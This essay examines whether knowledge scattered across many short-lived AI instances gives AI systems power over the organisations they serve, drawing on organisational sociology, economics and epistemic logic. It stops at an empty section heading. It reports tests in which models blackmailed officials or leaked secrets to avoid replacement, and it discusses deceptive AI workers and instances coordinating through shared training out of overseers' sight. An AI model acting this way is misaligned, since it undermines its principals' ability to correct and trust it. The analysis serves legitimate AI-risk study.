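# Whether knowledge spread across many AI instances amounts to control when no single agent holds it

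## The argument, the objection and three meanings of control

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to order parts, check invoices, write software and draft reports. The systems handle information about this work, and the people in charge of an organisation may never see most of it. One argument in the study of AI risk is that power will therefore gradually shift towards the systems. An objection is that the knowledge is scattered across a huge number of short-lived copies of a program, and no copy has enough of it to do much with, or any reason to try. How far the two sides really disagree depends partly on how such systems run and partly on what each side means by "control".

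Knowledge matters to this dispute because ignorance is one of the things that might hold AI systems back. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace described a world where AI systems somewhat more capable than the best humans do impressive work but do not gain power quickly, because of "lack of information, lack of rights, lack of access to positions of power". She added that they might take power in the long run if the rest of their situation did not change. A legislature can go on withholding rights from AI systems, and a board can keep them out of senior posts. Lack of information looks harder to maintain than either, because the systems need information to do their work, such as the contents of an invoice they are checking.

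### Models, instances and memory

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and puts out text. Its design and its weights, the numbers set by training, define it completely. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which part of such a system, if any, might count as a mind, distinguishes the model from its physical and virtual instances. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. Physical and virtual instances often don't correspond one to one. A single conversation can move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, while one chip serves many conversations at once.

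The hardware hardly matters for questions about who knows what, so an *instance* here is one running copy of a model in the virtual sense, with its own instructions and working text. The working text, which engineers call the context window, contains everything the instance has to go on besides its training: the instructions, the documents, the messages and its own output so far. A *session* is an instance's work from the opening instruction to the end of the task.

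All instances of a model share the general knowledge that training put into its weights, such as how value-added tax works or why bearings fail. What an instance learns on the job stays in its working text and does not change the weights. The argument about power concerns this second kind of knowledge. Saying that an instance "knows" a fact means that the fact is available to it and can affect what it does, and implies no view about minds.

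The working text is normally lost when the session ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its programming interface for them as "stateless", meaning that each request has to include the whole history of the conversation. A trial feature keeps a conversation on the server, but the conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and the server deletes it within an hour of its last use. More generally, a *stateless* system keeps nothing from one session to the next unless something outside the model records it.

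Such records are called *persistent memory* when later instances can read them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory where it can create, read, update and delete files that last between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, also starts each session with fresh working text. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways to carry knowledge between sessions. People write instruction files, and Claude writes notes for itself based on users' corrections and preferences. Instances forget by default, but a customer can change that in an afternoon.

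*Compartmentalisation* means giving each instance only the information its own task needs. This is separate from whether instances have notes from earlier work. An organisation could give its purchasing instances ten years of purchasing notes and show them nothing else, or it could let every instance read every file and keep no notes.

### A company with a million sessions

Suppose a manufacturer has handed its purchasing, accounts, maintenance and reporting to AI. It runs one million sessions a year, roughly 2,700 a day, each handling one role. A purchasing session reads quotations and places an order. An accounts session matches invoices to orders and books the cost. A maintenance session reads sensor data and schedules a repair, and a reporting session summarises the month's figures in two pages for the managers. Each of these instances is an *AI worker*, an AI that does a job for an organisation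 under human direction. The company, through its managers, is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf a worker acts.

In March an AI purchasing session switches to a cheaper make of bearing, which saves 40,000 dollars a year. Over the summer, maintenance sessions replace the new bearings twice as often as they replaced the old ones. Accounts sessions book the repair crews' overtime under wages, without mentioning bearings. The reporting sessions tell the managers that spending on parts has fallen, which is true. Meanwhile, stoppages and overtime have cost 150,000 dollars. AI sessions handled all the facts needed to show that the switch was a mistake, but no single session had all of them.

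Logicians would say that the workers have *distributed knowledge* of the mistake, meaning that the group would know about it if its members combined everything each of them knows. There is also an *information asymmetry* between the workers and the managers, since the workers know things relevant to a decision that the managers do not.

### The argument

In numbered form, the case for a shift of power runs as follows.

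1. AI workers do more and more of an organisation's work.
2. Doing the work gives them knowledge that their principals lack.
3. Whoever knows more about a decision has more say in it.
4. So power moves to the AI workers, even if each of them lacks legal rights and has access only to what its own job requires.

The claim about knowledge has good support. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) examine systems in which one AI agent hands subtasks to others, and they find several reasons why the supervisor ends up knowing less. The supervisor doesn't see what a subordinate has read in its context window unless the subordinate passes it on. The subordinate's weights are too hard to interpret to show why it acted as it did, and its explanation may leave out much of its reasoning. A human manager who has forty pages of reports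 on a million sessions is in no better position.

The step from knowledge to say over decisions is less obvious. Some of that say is delegated. Persuasion's *Delegation and Destruction*, an essay that applies the theory of organisations to AI, predicts that AI agents will know more than their human principals and react faster, and that people will probably grant them more and more authority. But a worker can also gain say that nobody granted. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a user who tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent decides whatever the instruction leaves open, such as which platforms to use and when to report back or ask for consent. Economists call this *real authority*: effective say over a decision, as opposed to the formal right to make it. Their models of how real authority follows information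 give the third premise its strongest support.

A better-known, related argument rests on competence. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page whose primary author is Grace, describes a scenario in which AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, people hand most decisions to them, and humans lose control of the future. The argument from knowledge doesn't require AI to be more competent than people. A brilliant owner can depend on a mediocre bookkeeper because the bookkeeper has read the ledger. This kind of dependence is also easier to escape, since the owner can read the ledger herself if she has time, but she cannot make herself more intelligent than a machine that outclasses her.

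Even so, the third premise depends on an unstated condition. As Rauba and colleagues point out, information asymmetry does no harm by itself if the subordinate reports truthfully and wants what the principal wants. The subordinate's greater say amounts to power over the principal only if the subordinate would use it for its own ends.

### The objection

1. Each instance holds a fragment of the knowledge.
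2. It forgets the fragment when its session ends.
3. It does not confer with the other instances.
4. It has no goal that the fragment would serve.
5. So there is no agent whose power grows.

This objection concerns the word "them" and doesn't challenge most of the argument's premises. "The AI workers know more than the managers" is true of the million sessions together, but each session knows far less than the managers about nearly everything and a little more about one order for bearings. If having a say requires somebody who both knows and chooses, the argument equivocates on "them", shifting from the collection that has the knowledge to the individual sessions that make the choices.

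To close that gap, the collection would need unified agency or, failing that, coordination. A system has *unified agency* when its parts act towards one consistent set of goals. *Coordination* means that each instance adjusts its actions to those of the others, through messages or shared expectations. Coordination can require more than a pool of facts. Two instances might each know that the bearings are bad and be ready to act if the other did, but neither could tell that the other knew. They would lack *common knowledge*, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

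Running on the same weights does not settle whether instances are a single agent. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for the individual, partly because it behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, brings in other companies' models, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. They argue that the number of AI actors in the story depends on goals, because the law can usefully penalise only something with stable, coherent goals. A group of instances might share all its goals, have competing goals, or have a mixture of both.

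Some of the objection's premises are weaker than others. The premise that each instance holds only a fragment follows from how the company has set up the work. The premise that instances forget is much weaker, for a reason that has little to do with memory features. The manufacturer's order history, repair log and ledger are records outside the model, and a later instance with the right permissions can read them. The premise that instances do not confer also depends on someone keeping them apart, and in 2026 agents whose operators meant to isolate them did pool what they knew.

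Isolation also has a drawback. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a sceptical essay that finds no support in the economic literature for catastrophe through delegation, lists conditions that make delegation harder. One is easy coordination among agents, so keeping instances apart helps. But another is that agents' information and actions are hidden from other agents as well as from the principal, and compartmentalisation creates this condition. A purchasing session with access to the repair log might have raised the alarm.

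The premise about goals is the hardest to assess. In its favour, Grace expects the output of AI labour to go mostly to society at large and the proceeds to the owners of the systems, which leaves little for the systems to accumulate. She allows one exception, which is that a system that writes advertisements might word them to satisfy the client and also slightly further its own aims. A purchasing session could do the same within its narrow role if it had aims beyond the order it was handling. Such aims could also outlast the session, since a model might identify with an objective that many deployments pursue at once. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes this possibility as a self in plural form.

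### Influence, control and loss of control

Even if every premise of the objection holds for the manufacturer, it does not follow that the managers run the company, because "control" can mean several things.

In its weakest sense, control means *influence on outcomes*. The million sessions have plenty of that, since they choose the supplier and which figure goes in the first line of the report. Influence requires no goal and no agent, so even a badly designed tax form has it.

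*Control* in the full sense is an agent's ability to steer outcomes towards its own goals, even against resistance. The ability to overcome resistance separates control from influence. If the operations manager orders a return to the old bearings and the purchasing sessions comply, the AI workers had only influence. But an agent is steering the outcome if later sessions keep finding reasons to stay with the new make, and reporting sessions leave out the failure rates, because staying with it serves some aim the instances have.

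*Loss of control* means that people cannot steer or correct a system, whether or not anyone else can. The manufacturer could lose control in this sense even if its AI workers were wholly obedient. Its managers want to cut costs but cannot find out why they are rising. The human buyers who would have recognised a bad bearing left two years ago, and switching off the purchasing system would stop the factory within a week.

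Each of these can occur without the others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) observes that most writing on the subject tries to show that AI systems might seize vast power, and that a further argument is needed to show that humans would lose theirs as a result. He borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales also mentions the reverse case, in which AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand or shape it. He sets this case aside because no AI system seizes power in it.

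Much of the dispute comes from people arguing about different cases. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes increasingly difficult once machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment. His claim is about what people can no longer do, so replying that no instance has a goal of its own doesn't address it. The counterargument on the same wiki page does address it. It is that owning software far superior to themselves does not generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes.

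Other definitions of loss of control require an agent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of how AI might escape human direction, treats agency as integral to every threat model it covers and autonomy as a necessary condition for loss of control. Showing that there is no agent would therefore rule out loss of control under the review's definition, but not under Christiano's. The review also defines agency broadly, to include acting autonomously, making plans and using tools as well as pursuing goals, so a purchasing session has a fair amount of agency for the ten minutes it lasts.

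The evidence needed for the argument's conclusion, that power moves to the AI workers, therefore depends on what "power" means. If it means influence, the premises nearly establish the conclusion on their own. If it means control, someone has to identify an agent, either a single instance or a coordinated group, with a goal that the knowledge serves. Evidence that people are losing control would come from testing whether the managers can still find out what went wrong with the bearings, reverse the decision, and keep the factory running in the meantime.

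## How knowing more than the employer turns into power

The argument's third premise, that whoever knows more about a decision has more say in it, is much older than AI. Sociologists drew it from studies of officials, hospital staff and factory mechanics, and economists later worked out the conditions under which it holds. Both were describing people who keep a job for years, remember what they learn and care about their careers. An AI worker may do none of these things, so the findings may not fully apply to it.

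### Officials, attendants and mechanics

In *Bureaucracy*, an essay published shortly after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of how officials gain power by knowing more than the rulers they serve. He compared a ruler facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts, whether the ruler was a king, a parliament or an elected president. When Frederick the Great decreed the abolition of serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored the decrees as a dilettante's passing ideas. Weber also thought officials protect their advantage through secrecy. The Persian shah's treasury officials used a secret script, and the Prussian authorities published only statistics that could not harm the bureaucracy's plans. For the same reason, officials resist when a parliament tries to use its own experts to learn about their work.

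Weber accepted that officials sometimes lose to their rulers. Being indispensable is not enough to give them power, he pointed out, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies and had none. He thought officials were weaker under a constitutional king, who hears the public criticise them, than under an absolute monarch, who depends on them for all his information. They are also weaker when ambitious juniors are waiting to replace anyone who is uncooperative. But getting more information from the same officials doesn't help a ruler. The Russian tsar's ministries fought one another by sending him long memoranda, which he could not judge. Weber chose his historical examples to illustrate his account, so they show that expertise has defeated rulers but not how often.

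In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), the American sociologist David Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates often have more power than their rank suggests. He argued that they control access to people, information and "instrumentalities", meaning equipment, money and other means of getting things done, and that this makes their superiors depend on them. One of his examples came from Thomas Scheff's study of a state mental hospital, where the ward doctors stayed only briefly, had too much administration to do and took little interest in it. The attendants took over some of the doctors' duties and in return got more say over patients. If a doctor broke this unspoken bargain, the attendants withheld information and stopped shielding him from the many patients who wanted his attention. Mechanic also suggested that such power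 depends partly on how easily an organisation can replace the person. He drew his hypotheses from other people's studies and did not test them on new data.

For *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier studied a postal cheque centre in Paris from 1954 and factories of the state tobacco monopoly from 1956, mainly by interviewing people at every level. *Michel Crozier* (Musselin, 2024) recounts his finding that the people making decisions at the cheque centre lacked information, and that those who had it had no interest in passing it on.

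Crozier's best-known example comes from the tobacco factories, where rules settled almost everything, including who did which job. The main exception was when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance men knew how to repair the machines, so production workers and supervisors depended on them, although the maintenance men had no formal authority over either. The maintenance men protected this position by teaching newcomers by word of mouth and discouraging anyone else from tinkering. Written repair instructions had disappeared from the factories. Crozier concluded that power in an organisation goes to the people who can deal with whatever remains uncertain. He had studied only a few workplaces, though, and the tobacco workers had very secure jobs. A private employer might have sacked the maintenance men and hired others.

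Crozier criticised earlier theorists of management for treating workers as cogs. AcaWiki's summary of his book, *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, quotes him as writing that a human being also has a head and is "free to play his own game". The maintenance men had rare knowledge, but they also had interests of their own and could choose whom to help and how fast. A repair manual contains much the same knowledge but has no power over anyone, because it has no interests and makes no choices.

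### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave economists their standard model of how a worker's knowledge turns into power in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A principal has the formal right to choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous, so nobody wants to choose blindly. The principal investigates and learns the facts with probability *E*, and the worker learns them with probability *e*. If the principal learns the facts, she picks her favorite project. If only the worker learns them, the worker proposes its own favorite, and she approves it because she expects an informed proposal to be better than doing nothing. If neither learns the facts, no project goes ahead.

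The worker's proposal therefore decides the matter when the principal is ignorant and the worker is not. The probability of this, (1 − *E*)*e*, is the worker's real authority. Suppose the manufacturer's manager signs every order, and so has all the formal authority, but understands only one purchase in five well enough to choose for herself. The purchasing worker understands nine in ten. Then *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, and the worker's proposal decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of purchases. The manager decides 20%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and nobody buys anything.

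The formula also corrects the third premise, since knowing more than the principal is not enough to give the worker control. If *E* were 0.95 and *e* were 0.99, the worker would still know more than the manager, but its proposals would decide only about 5% of purchases. Its proposals decide a purchase only when she doesn't know the facts, so she can take back control by learning them herself, however expert the worker is.

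Real authority can also be harmless. Write *B* for what the principal gains from her favourite project, and *aB* for what she can expect to gain from the worker's favourite, where *a* measures how closely their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of finding things out, her expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e* · *aB*.

If the employer's and the worker's interests coincide, *a* = 1 and she gets 0.2*B* + 0.72*B* = 0.92*B*. She misses out only in the 8% of cases in which nobody knows enough. The worker decides 72% of purchases, but she loses nothing as a result, because it chooses what she would have chosen. If *a* is only 0.5, she gets 0.2*B* + 0.36*B* = 0.56*B*, which is 0.36*B* less because their interests differ.

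Even then she does much better than the 0.2*B* she would get without the worker, so she keeps approving its proposals. If she expected them to do her more harm than good, she would turn them down and the worker would lose its real authority. So in this model a hostile expert has power over the principal only if she believes it is at least partly on her side.

The model also suggests why dependence tends to deepen. A small increase in *E* gains the principal (1 − *ae*)*B* times the increase, because her own knowledge matters less when the worker would have made a good choice anyway. If their interests coincide and the worker understands half of all purchases, raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.3 gains the manager 0.05*B*. If the worker understands nine in ten, the same increase gains her 0.01*B*. A sensible manager with a good worker therefore stops reading the files. Aghion and Tirole add that a worker's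 real authority grows when the principal has too many matters to oversee or must decide urgently, and a manager with a million sessions a year has both problems.

### What an expert with an interest will report

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the worker proposes a project and the principal approves or rejects it. But a principal could instead ask the worker for the facts and decide for herself. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much she can expect to learn by asking.

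Suppose the purchasing worker knows how many spare bearings the factory ought to hold, on a scale from 0 for an empty shelf to 1 for a full warehouse. The manager knows only that every value is equally likely. The worker wants her to hold slightly more than is best for her, by an amount *b*, perhaps because it is responsible for stoppages but not for storage costs. The worker can report any value without penalty, and the manager cannot check the report. Each of them has a loss proportional to the square of the difference between the stock held and the stock they want.

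Exact reports cannot work here if *b* is more than zero. With *b* = 0.05, a worker who knows that the right number is 0.50 would like the manager to hold 0.55. If she took reports at face value, the worker would say 0.55. If she learned to subtract 0.05, it would say 0.60, and so on. Vague reports can survive, however. The worker says which of a few ranges the number falls in, and the manager holds the midpoint of that range. For the worker to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports when the number falls exactly on the border between them. In this standard case, that condition makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. All the ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so their number *N* must satisfy

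2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the worker can send at most three distinguishable messages: "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". The manager then holds 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A worker who knows the number is at the upper border, 0.47, wants about 0.52, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The low ranges are narrower because reporting a low number goes against the worker's interest, which makes the report easier to believe.

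A smaller gap allows more detail. With *b* = 0.01 the worker can send seven different messages, and with *b* = 0 he can report the exact number and the manager can believe it. Once *b* reaches 0.25, she can learn nothing by asking. These are upper limits, since a manager who ignores the worker learns nothing whatever *b* is.

So a five-point difference in what they want reduces a precise number to "low", "middling" or "high". With only those three messages to go on, the manager has an average squared error of about 0.016. If she let the worker choose the stock level, it would always overshoot by 0.05, and the squared error would be 0.0025. She does better by handing the decision to a worker she knows to be slightly biased than by questioning it and deciding herself. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that this holds more generally, as long as the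 conflict of interest is small compared with the principal's uncertainty. In such cases the worker can gain control of the decision without seizing it, because the principal has good reason to hand it over.

Together, the models and the fieldwork suggest that a worker's information advantage becomes power over the principal when three requirements are met: the worker's goals differ from the principal's, the worker has some choice about what to report or propose, and nobody else can easily supply the same knowledge. Both models assume the third requirement, since the principal in each has only one worker to ask.

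### When others know the same thing

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) examines what happens to workers when that assumption fails. Employers record calls, screens and messages, and can use the recordings to train AI that does similar work. In the paper's model, a firm employs workers for two periods. What they reveal in the first period trains an AI system, which the firm can fall back on when it negotiates wages in the second.

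In the model, a worker gets a share of what the firm would lose without her. Suppose a human buyer's work is worth 100,000 dollars a year and her share is half. Without AI, the firm pays her 50,000. If AI trained on last year's records could do 80,000 dollars' worth of her work, the firm would lose only 20,000 by letting her go, and her wage falls to 10,000. She can protect herself by revealing less, but her colleagues' records train the system too, and the more they have already revealed, the less holding back helps her. If workers lose nothing by withholding, they all do it. The firm then gets neither useful work in the first period nor a useful system in the second, and both the firm and its workers end up worse off than if the AI had never existed.

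One remedy is to let each worker own her data and sell it. This removes the reason to hide knowledge, but it can still leave the workers with nothing. If two workers know exactly the same things, then once the firm has either worker's records, it has no reason to pay for the other's. If the two bargain jointly, the firm gets no records if talks fail, so they can claim a share of the whole gain. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out conflicts within the union.

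The paper's experiments offer some support for the claim that workers hold back. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the 2026 version of the experiment, which used 971 people from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that AI can be trained on records of their behaviour, including their survey answers. Of these, 41% turned down 10 dollars for their past survey data, compared with 25% of people whose video left this out. They gave up real money, but only a little, and survey answers are very different from what a worker learns over twenty years, such as which supplier delivers late.

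In the 2025 draft, people who had seen the video also asked for 13 dollars more than the others to complete a long follow-up survey meant to train an AI model of them. When participants were reminded that the researchers might use somebody else's data if the price was too high, the difference was only 4 dollars. The 13-dollar difference was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that people ask for less when they realise others could take their place.

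On this account, an AI instance is in a very weak position because any other instance of the same model can know what it knows if given the same documents. The account also assumes that workers withhold information to protect next year's wage, and an instance handling a ten-minute purchasing session has no future wage to protect. If it withholds information anyway, it must have another reason, such as its training or instructions. To gain by withholding information jointly, instances would need to coordinate, as workers in a union do.

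### Principal-agent theory applied to AI

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts for another, knows more, and may want something different. Kolt mainly uses this theory to identify the problems AI agents raise, and the common law of agency to find principles for dealing with them. That law consists of judge-made rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. The problems are information asymmetry, the agent's discretion in how it carries out its task, and loyalty. American law defines an agent as someone who consents to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An AI agent fits the first half of that definition much more easily than the second.

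Employers usually reward good work, monitor it and punish abuses. Kolt thinks these remedies might all fail with AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure so that people can see what AI agents are doing and hold someone liable for the harm they cause.

Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about economics, and illustrate its usual solution with a gold mine. Hard work raises the chance of a good strike from one third to two thirds, but the owner cannot see whether the miner is working hard. A good strike is worth 2,000 dollars and a poor result 500. On a fixed wage the miner slacks off, and the owner can expect 1,000 dollars. If she pays a bonus of 100 dollars for a good strike, the miner works hard and she can expect about 1,433. The bonus gives him a reason to work hard even though she still cannot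 see what he does underground.

It isn't obvious what would replace the bonus for an AI worker, since an instance has no use for 100 dollars. But developers, unlike mine owners, can train the worker to want what the principal wants. Successful training would bring *a* close to 1 and *b* close to 0, making the worker's real authority harmless. Rauba and colleagues reply that training signals have not stopped models from developing goals such as self-preservation. They rely partly on tests in simulated workplaces, where models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. These tests show that a model can act against its principal in a situation built to provoke it, but they don't measure the size of the gap in an ordinary purchasing session, which the theory needs. It is also unclear whether many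 instances would share the same gap.

Rauba and colleagues also use the theory to classify the ways an AI worker could deceive. Economists call it *adverse selection* when one party hides what it is like before a deal, as the seller of a bad used car does, and *moral hazard* when it hides what it does afterwards, like an employee who slacks off unseen. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating a model's public release as the moment of hiring. A model that behaves well in testing to win its developer's trust, and abuses that trust later, is then a case of adverse selection. A model that is already working and withholds from its principal what it learns is a case of moral hazard. The manufacturer needs better tests before it buys the system to guard against the first, and checks on the work to guard against the second.

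Rauba and colleagues' central claim is that deception is a rational response for an AI agent that has conflicting goals, private information and an awareness of how people oversee it. The older models imply something close to this, but they also require the agent's knowledge to be hard to get elsewhere. Rauba and colleagues require only that the principal can't easily watch everything the agent does, arguing that if watching were easy there would be little reason to delegate. That is a good reply to anyone who expects better technology to abolish information asymmetry. But a manager who wants to know about bearings can ask another worker instead of watching the first one.

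### Questioning, copying and replacing an AI worker

The manufacturer's manager can question an AI worker far more thoroughly than the tobacco monopoly's directors could question a mechanic. If the company saves the working text of a purchasing session, she can read the same quotations the AI worker read. Crawford and Sobel's result assumes that she cannot check what she is told, but here she often can. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that when a seller can prove its claims, a sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out, so the seller does best to reveal everything.

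Somebody still has to do the checking, however. Rauba and colleagues note that reading through an agent's work can take a person longer than doing the task. A supervising AI helps, but it can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and language models tend to lose information in very long texts. An instance's explanations can also be incomplete, so the manager can learn more from saved text about the facts than about motives. If nobody saved the text, she may have no one to ask, because the session that chose the cheaper bearings in March ended that month. A new instance can look at the order and suggest a reason for it, but only by guessing, as a newly hired buyer would.

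Even partial checking can shift authority. If the manager, with help, comes to understand 60% of purchases instead of 20%, the worker's proposals determine 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of them, half as many as before. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager sees little reason to make that effort as long as the worker seems good.

Copying is a more radical option that no employer of humans has. The company can give a fresh instance the documents from the March session and ask it to choose a supplier again. This is an effective and inexpensive way to recover facts. Crozier's mechanics could make their knowledge scarce by removing the manuals, but an instance can't similarly withhold documents that the company keeps.

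Checking one instance's report against another's is less useful when the worker is biased. If training has given a model a leaning towards holding large stocks, a second instance of the same model may well share it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Weber's constitutional king benefited from hearing people outside the bureaucracy. Here, a different developer's model or a human buyer could play that role, working from the original documents and not from the first worker's summary. That costs more than starting another session, and it becomes impossible if the company has dismissed everybody who can judge a bearing.

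A single instance is also easy to replace, though replacement is hard at another level. The company can end any session and start a new one within seconds, which makes an instance easier to replace than any official or attendant ever was. By Weber's and Mechanic's reasoning, a single instance should have almost no power of its own. The simulated tests complicate this slightly, because the prospect of replacement led some models to misbehave, whereas Weber expected it to keep officials in line. But an instance that resists its replacement has to do so before its session ends, with the access its job provides.

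Replacing the AI model that all the sessions run on is harder. Its general skill at purchasing is in its weights, and the manufacturer cannot copy that skill into a manual. It can only keep paying for the model or switch to another supplier's. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) points out that information anyone can copy at trivial cost fetches a price close to zero in a competitive market, and that those who can gather, process and control it at scale then capture most of its value. So if the manufacturer comes to depend on its purchasing system, bargaining power may well go to the firm that sells it. That firm has its own goals, lasts for years and can raise its prices.

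Knowing more than the manager gives the AI worker itself power only under fairly narrow conditions. The manager must not look at the record, or must have none to look at. She must have no independent source that she can practically consult. And the worker must be biased away from what she wants without her noticing. All of this could be true of a particular order for bearings, and the worker would then have real authority over that order and use it badly. Ending the session wouldn't correct the bias if it came from the model's training, since the next purchasing session would start with the same bias.

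## What splitting knowledge takes away and what shared memory restores

Each of Weber's officials and Crozier's mechanics kept what he knew in his own head, whereas the manufacturer's AI workers keep what they know in a million separate working texts, most of which disappear within minutes. An objector can accept that a biased worker with real authority has power and still deny that the AI workers have much power, because the facts they would need never come together in one place. This objection can be stated most exactly in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with who knows what.

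### Knowledge that no instance has

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied epistemic logic to networks of computers. Like a purchasing session, a processor in a network can act only on information that has reached it. Halpern and Moses count a processor as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every situation the processor could not distinguish from its actual one.

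Suppose the bearings at the factory could be the old make or the new one, and could be wearing out at the normal rate or fast. That gives four possible situations. In fact they are the new make and are wearing out fast. A purchasing session sees only the make, so it can't rule out that the new bearings are wearing normally. A maintenance session sees only the wear, so it can't rule out that the fast-wearing bearings are the old make. Only the true situation fits both observations, so the two sessions have distributed knowledge that the new make wears out fast, although neither of them knows it.

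One instance knows *p*, that the factory has switched to a new make of bearing. Another knows that *p* implies *q*, that is, if the factory has switched, the new make wears out fast. Together these give *q*. But an instance reordering bearings sees a low price and no reason to avoid it, and an instance repairing a pump sees a worn bearing and fits another. Neither can act on *q*. Only a reader who had seen everything could, and the objector argues that the company has no such reader.

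Forgetting does more damage than splitting. Someone could put split knowledge back together, but forgotten knowledge is lost unless a record survives. Halpern and Moses define distributed knowledge by the information available to a group's members at a given moment. Once the March purchasing session has ended and nobody has kept its working text, that information may no longer include the switch. A reader who combined everything the remaining sessions know would then not learn of it.

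Halpern and Moses describe a series of states stronger than distributed knowledge. In the first, somebody in the group knows the fact; in the next, everybody knows it; then everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on up to common knowledge. When each processor in a network has its own memory, these states are all distinct, and for any two adjacent states, some task requires the stronger one. Reversing the order for bearings requires only one purchasing session that knows *q*. Other tasks require a stronger state, and the usual example is the muddy children puzzle.

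Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both answer no. He asks again, and both answer yes. Alice has worked out that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. Bob has reasoned the same way about her. Without the announcement, they would have kept answering no, because Alice could not be sure that Bob had seen any mud. Halpern and Moses add that it would not have helped if the father had secretly told each child the same thing. A notice on a board that all the sessions read can therefore have an effect that private copies of it can't, however many there are.

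### Two generals and a messenger

Some joint actions require common knowledge. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray formalised in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. If both attack at once they win, and if one attacks alone it loses, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. The message arrives, but A doesn't know that, so B sends back a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows A won't attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

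No number of messages is enough. Suppose some plans did work, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it got through. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't get through, since the plan guarantees that neither ever attacks alone. So the plan would work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. A plan with no messages also fails, because B would never hear about the attack.

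Halpern and Moses used the ladder to explain the result. Each message that arrives takes the generals up one rung, but common knowledge lies above every rung. *Common knowledge revisited*, a later paper by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, sets out the two theorems behind this. Generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking. If no message is guaranteed to arrive, sending messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them.

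Two AI workers would be in the generals' position if one had to cancel a supply contract while the other stopped the production line, and either step alone would ruin the plan. Most joint work doesn't require such close coordination. A maintenance session can leave a note about the bearings, and a purchasing session can act on it a week later even if the maintenance session never learns that it did. Halpern and Moses describe weaker states of knowledge that are enough for actions that only have to happen eventually, or within a fixed time of each other. Real systems can often reach these states.

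The proof also rules out only certain coordination, so the generals can still coordinate with high probability. Suppose each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of being captured. General A sends three and attacks whatever happens, and General B attacks if any of them arrives. A attacks alone only if all three are captured, which happens one time in a thousand. A cautious general might refuse those odds, but others would accept them.

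The problem also assumes that the generals have no plan when the night begins. People can have common knowledge by belonging to a community. For example, licensed drivers all know what a red light means and count on one another to know it. Halpern and Moses compare this to information that processors have before they join a system. Instances of one model have a lot of this information because they all start from the same weights. If training had given every instance the same response to the same signal, they could act together without exchanging messages. The coordinated attack result doesn't rule this out, though whether training gives them a goal worth acting on together is a separate question.

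### Five facts in a million sessions

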